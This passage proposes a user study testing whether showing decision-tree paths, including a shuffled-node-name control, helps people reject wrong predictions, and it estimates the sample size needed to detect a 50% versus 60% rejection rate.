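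To test this for trees, an experiment would need one group that sees the class and its confidence, and another that also sees the path. A third group could see paths with the node names shuffled. If shuffled names convinced people as often as the real ones, the path would be persuading people regardless of its content. Suppose people reject 50% of wrong predictions when they see only the class and confidence, and 60% when they also see the path. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 390 judgements of wrong predictions in each group, or roughly 80 people who each judge five. The real number would be somewhat higher because answers from the same person tend to be similar, but still smaller than the groups that Bogani and colleagues recruited.
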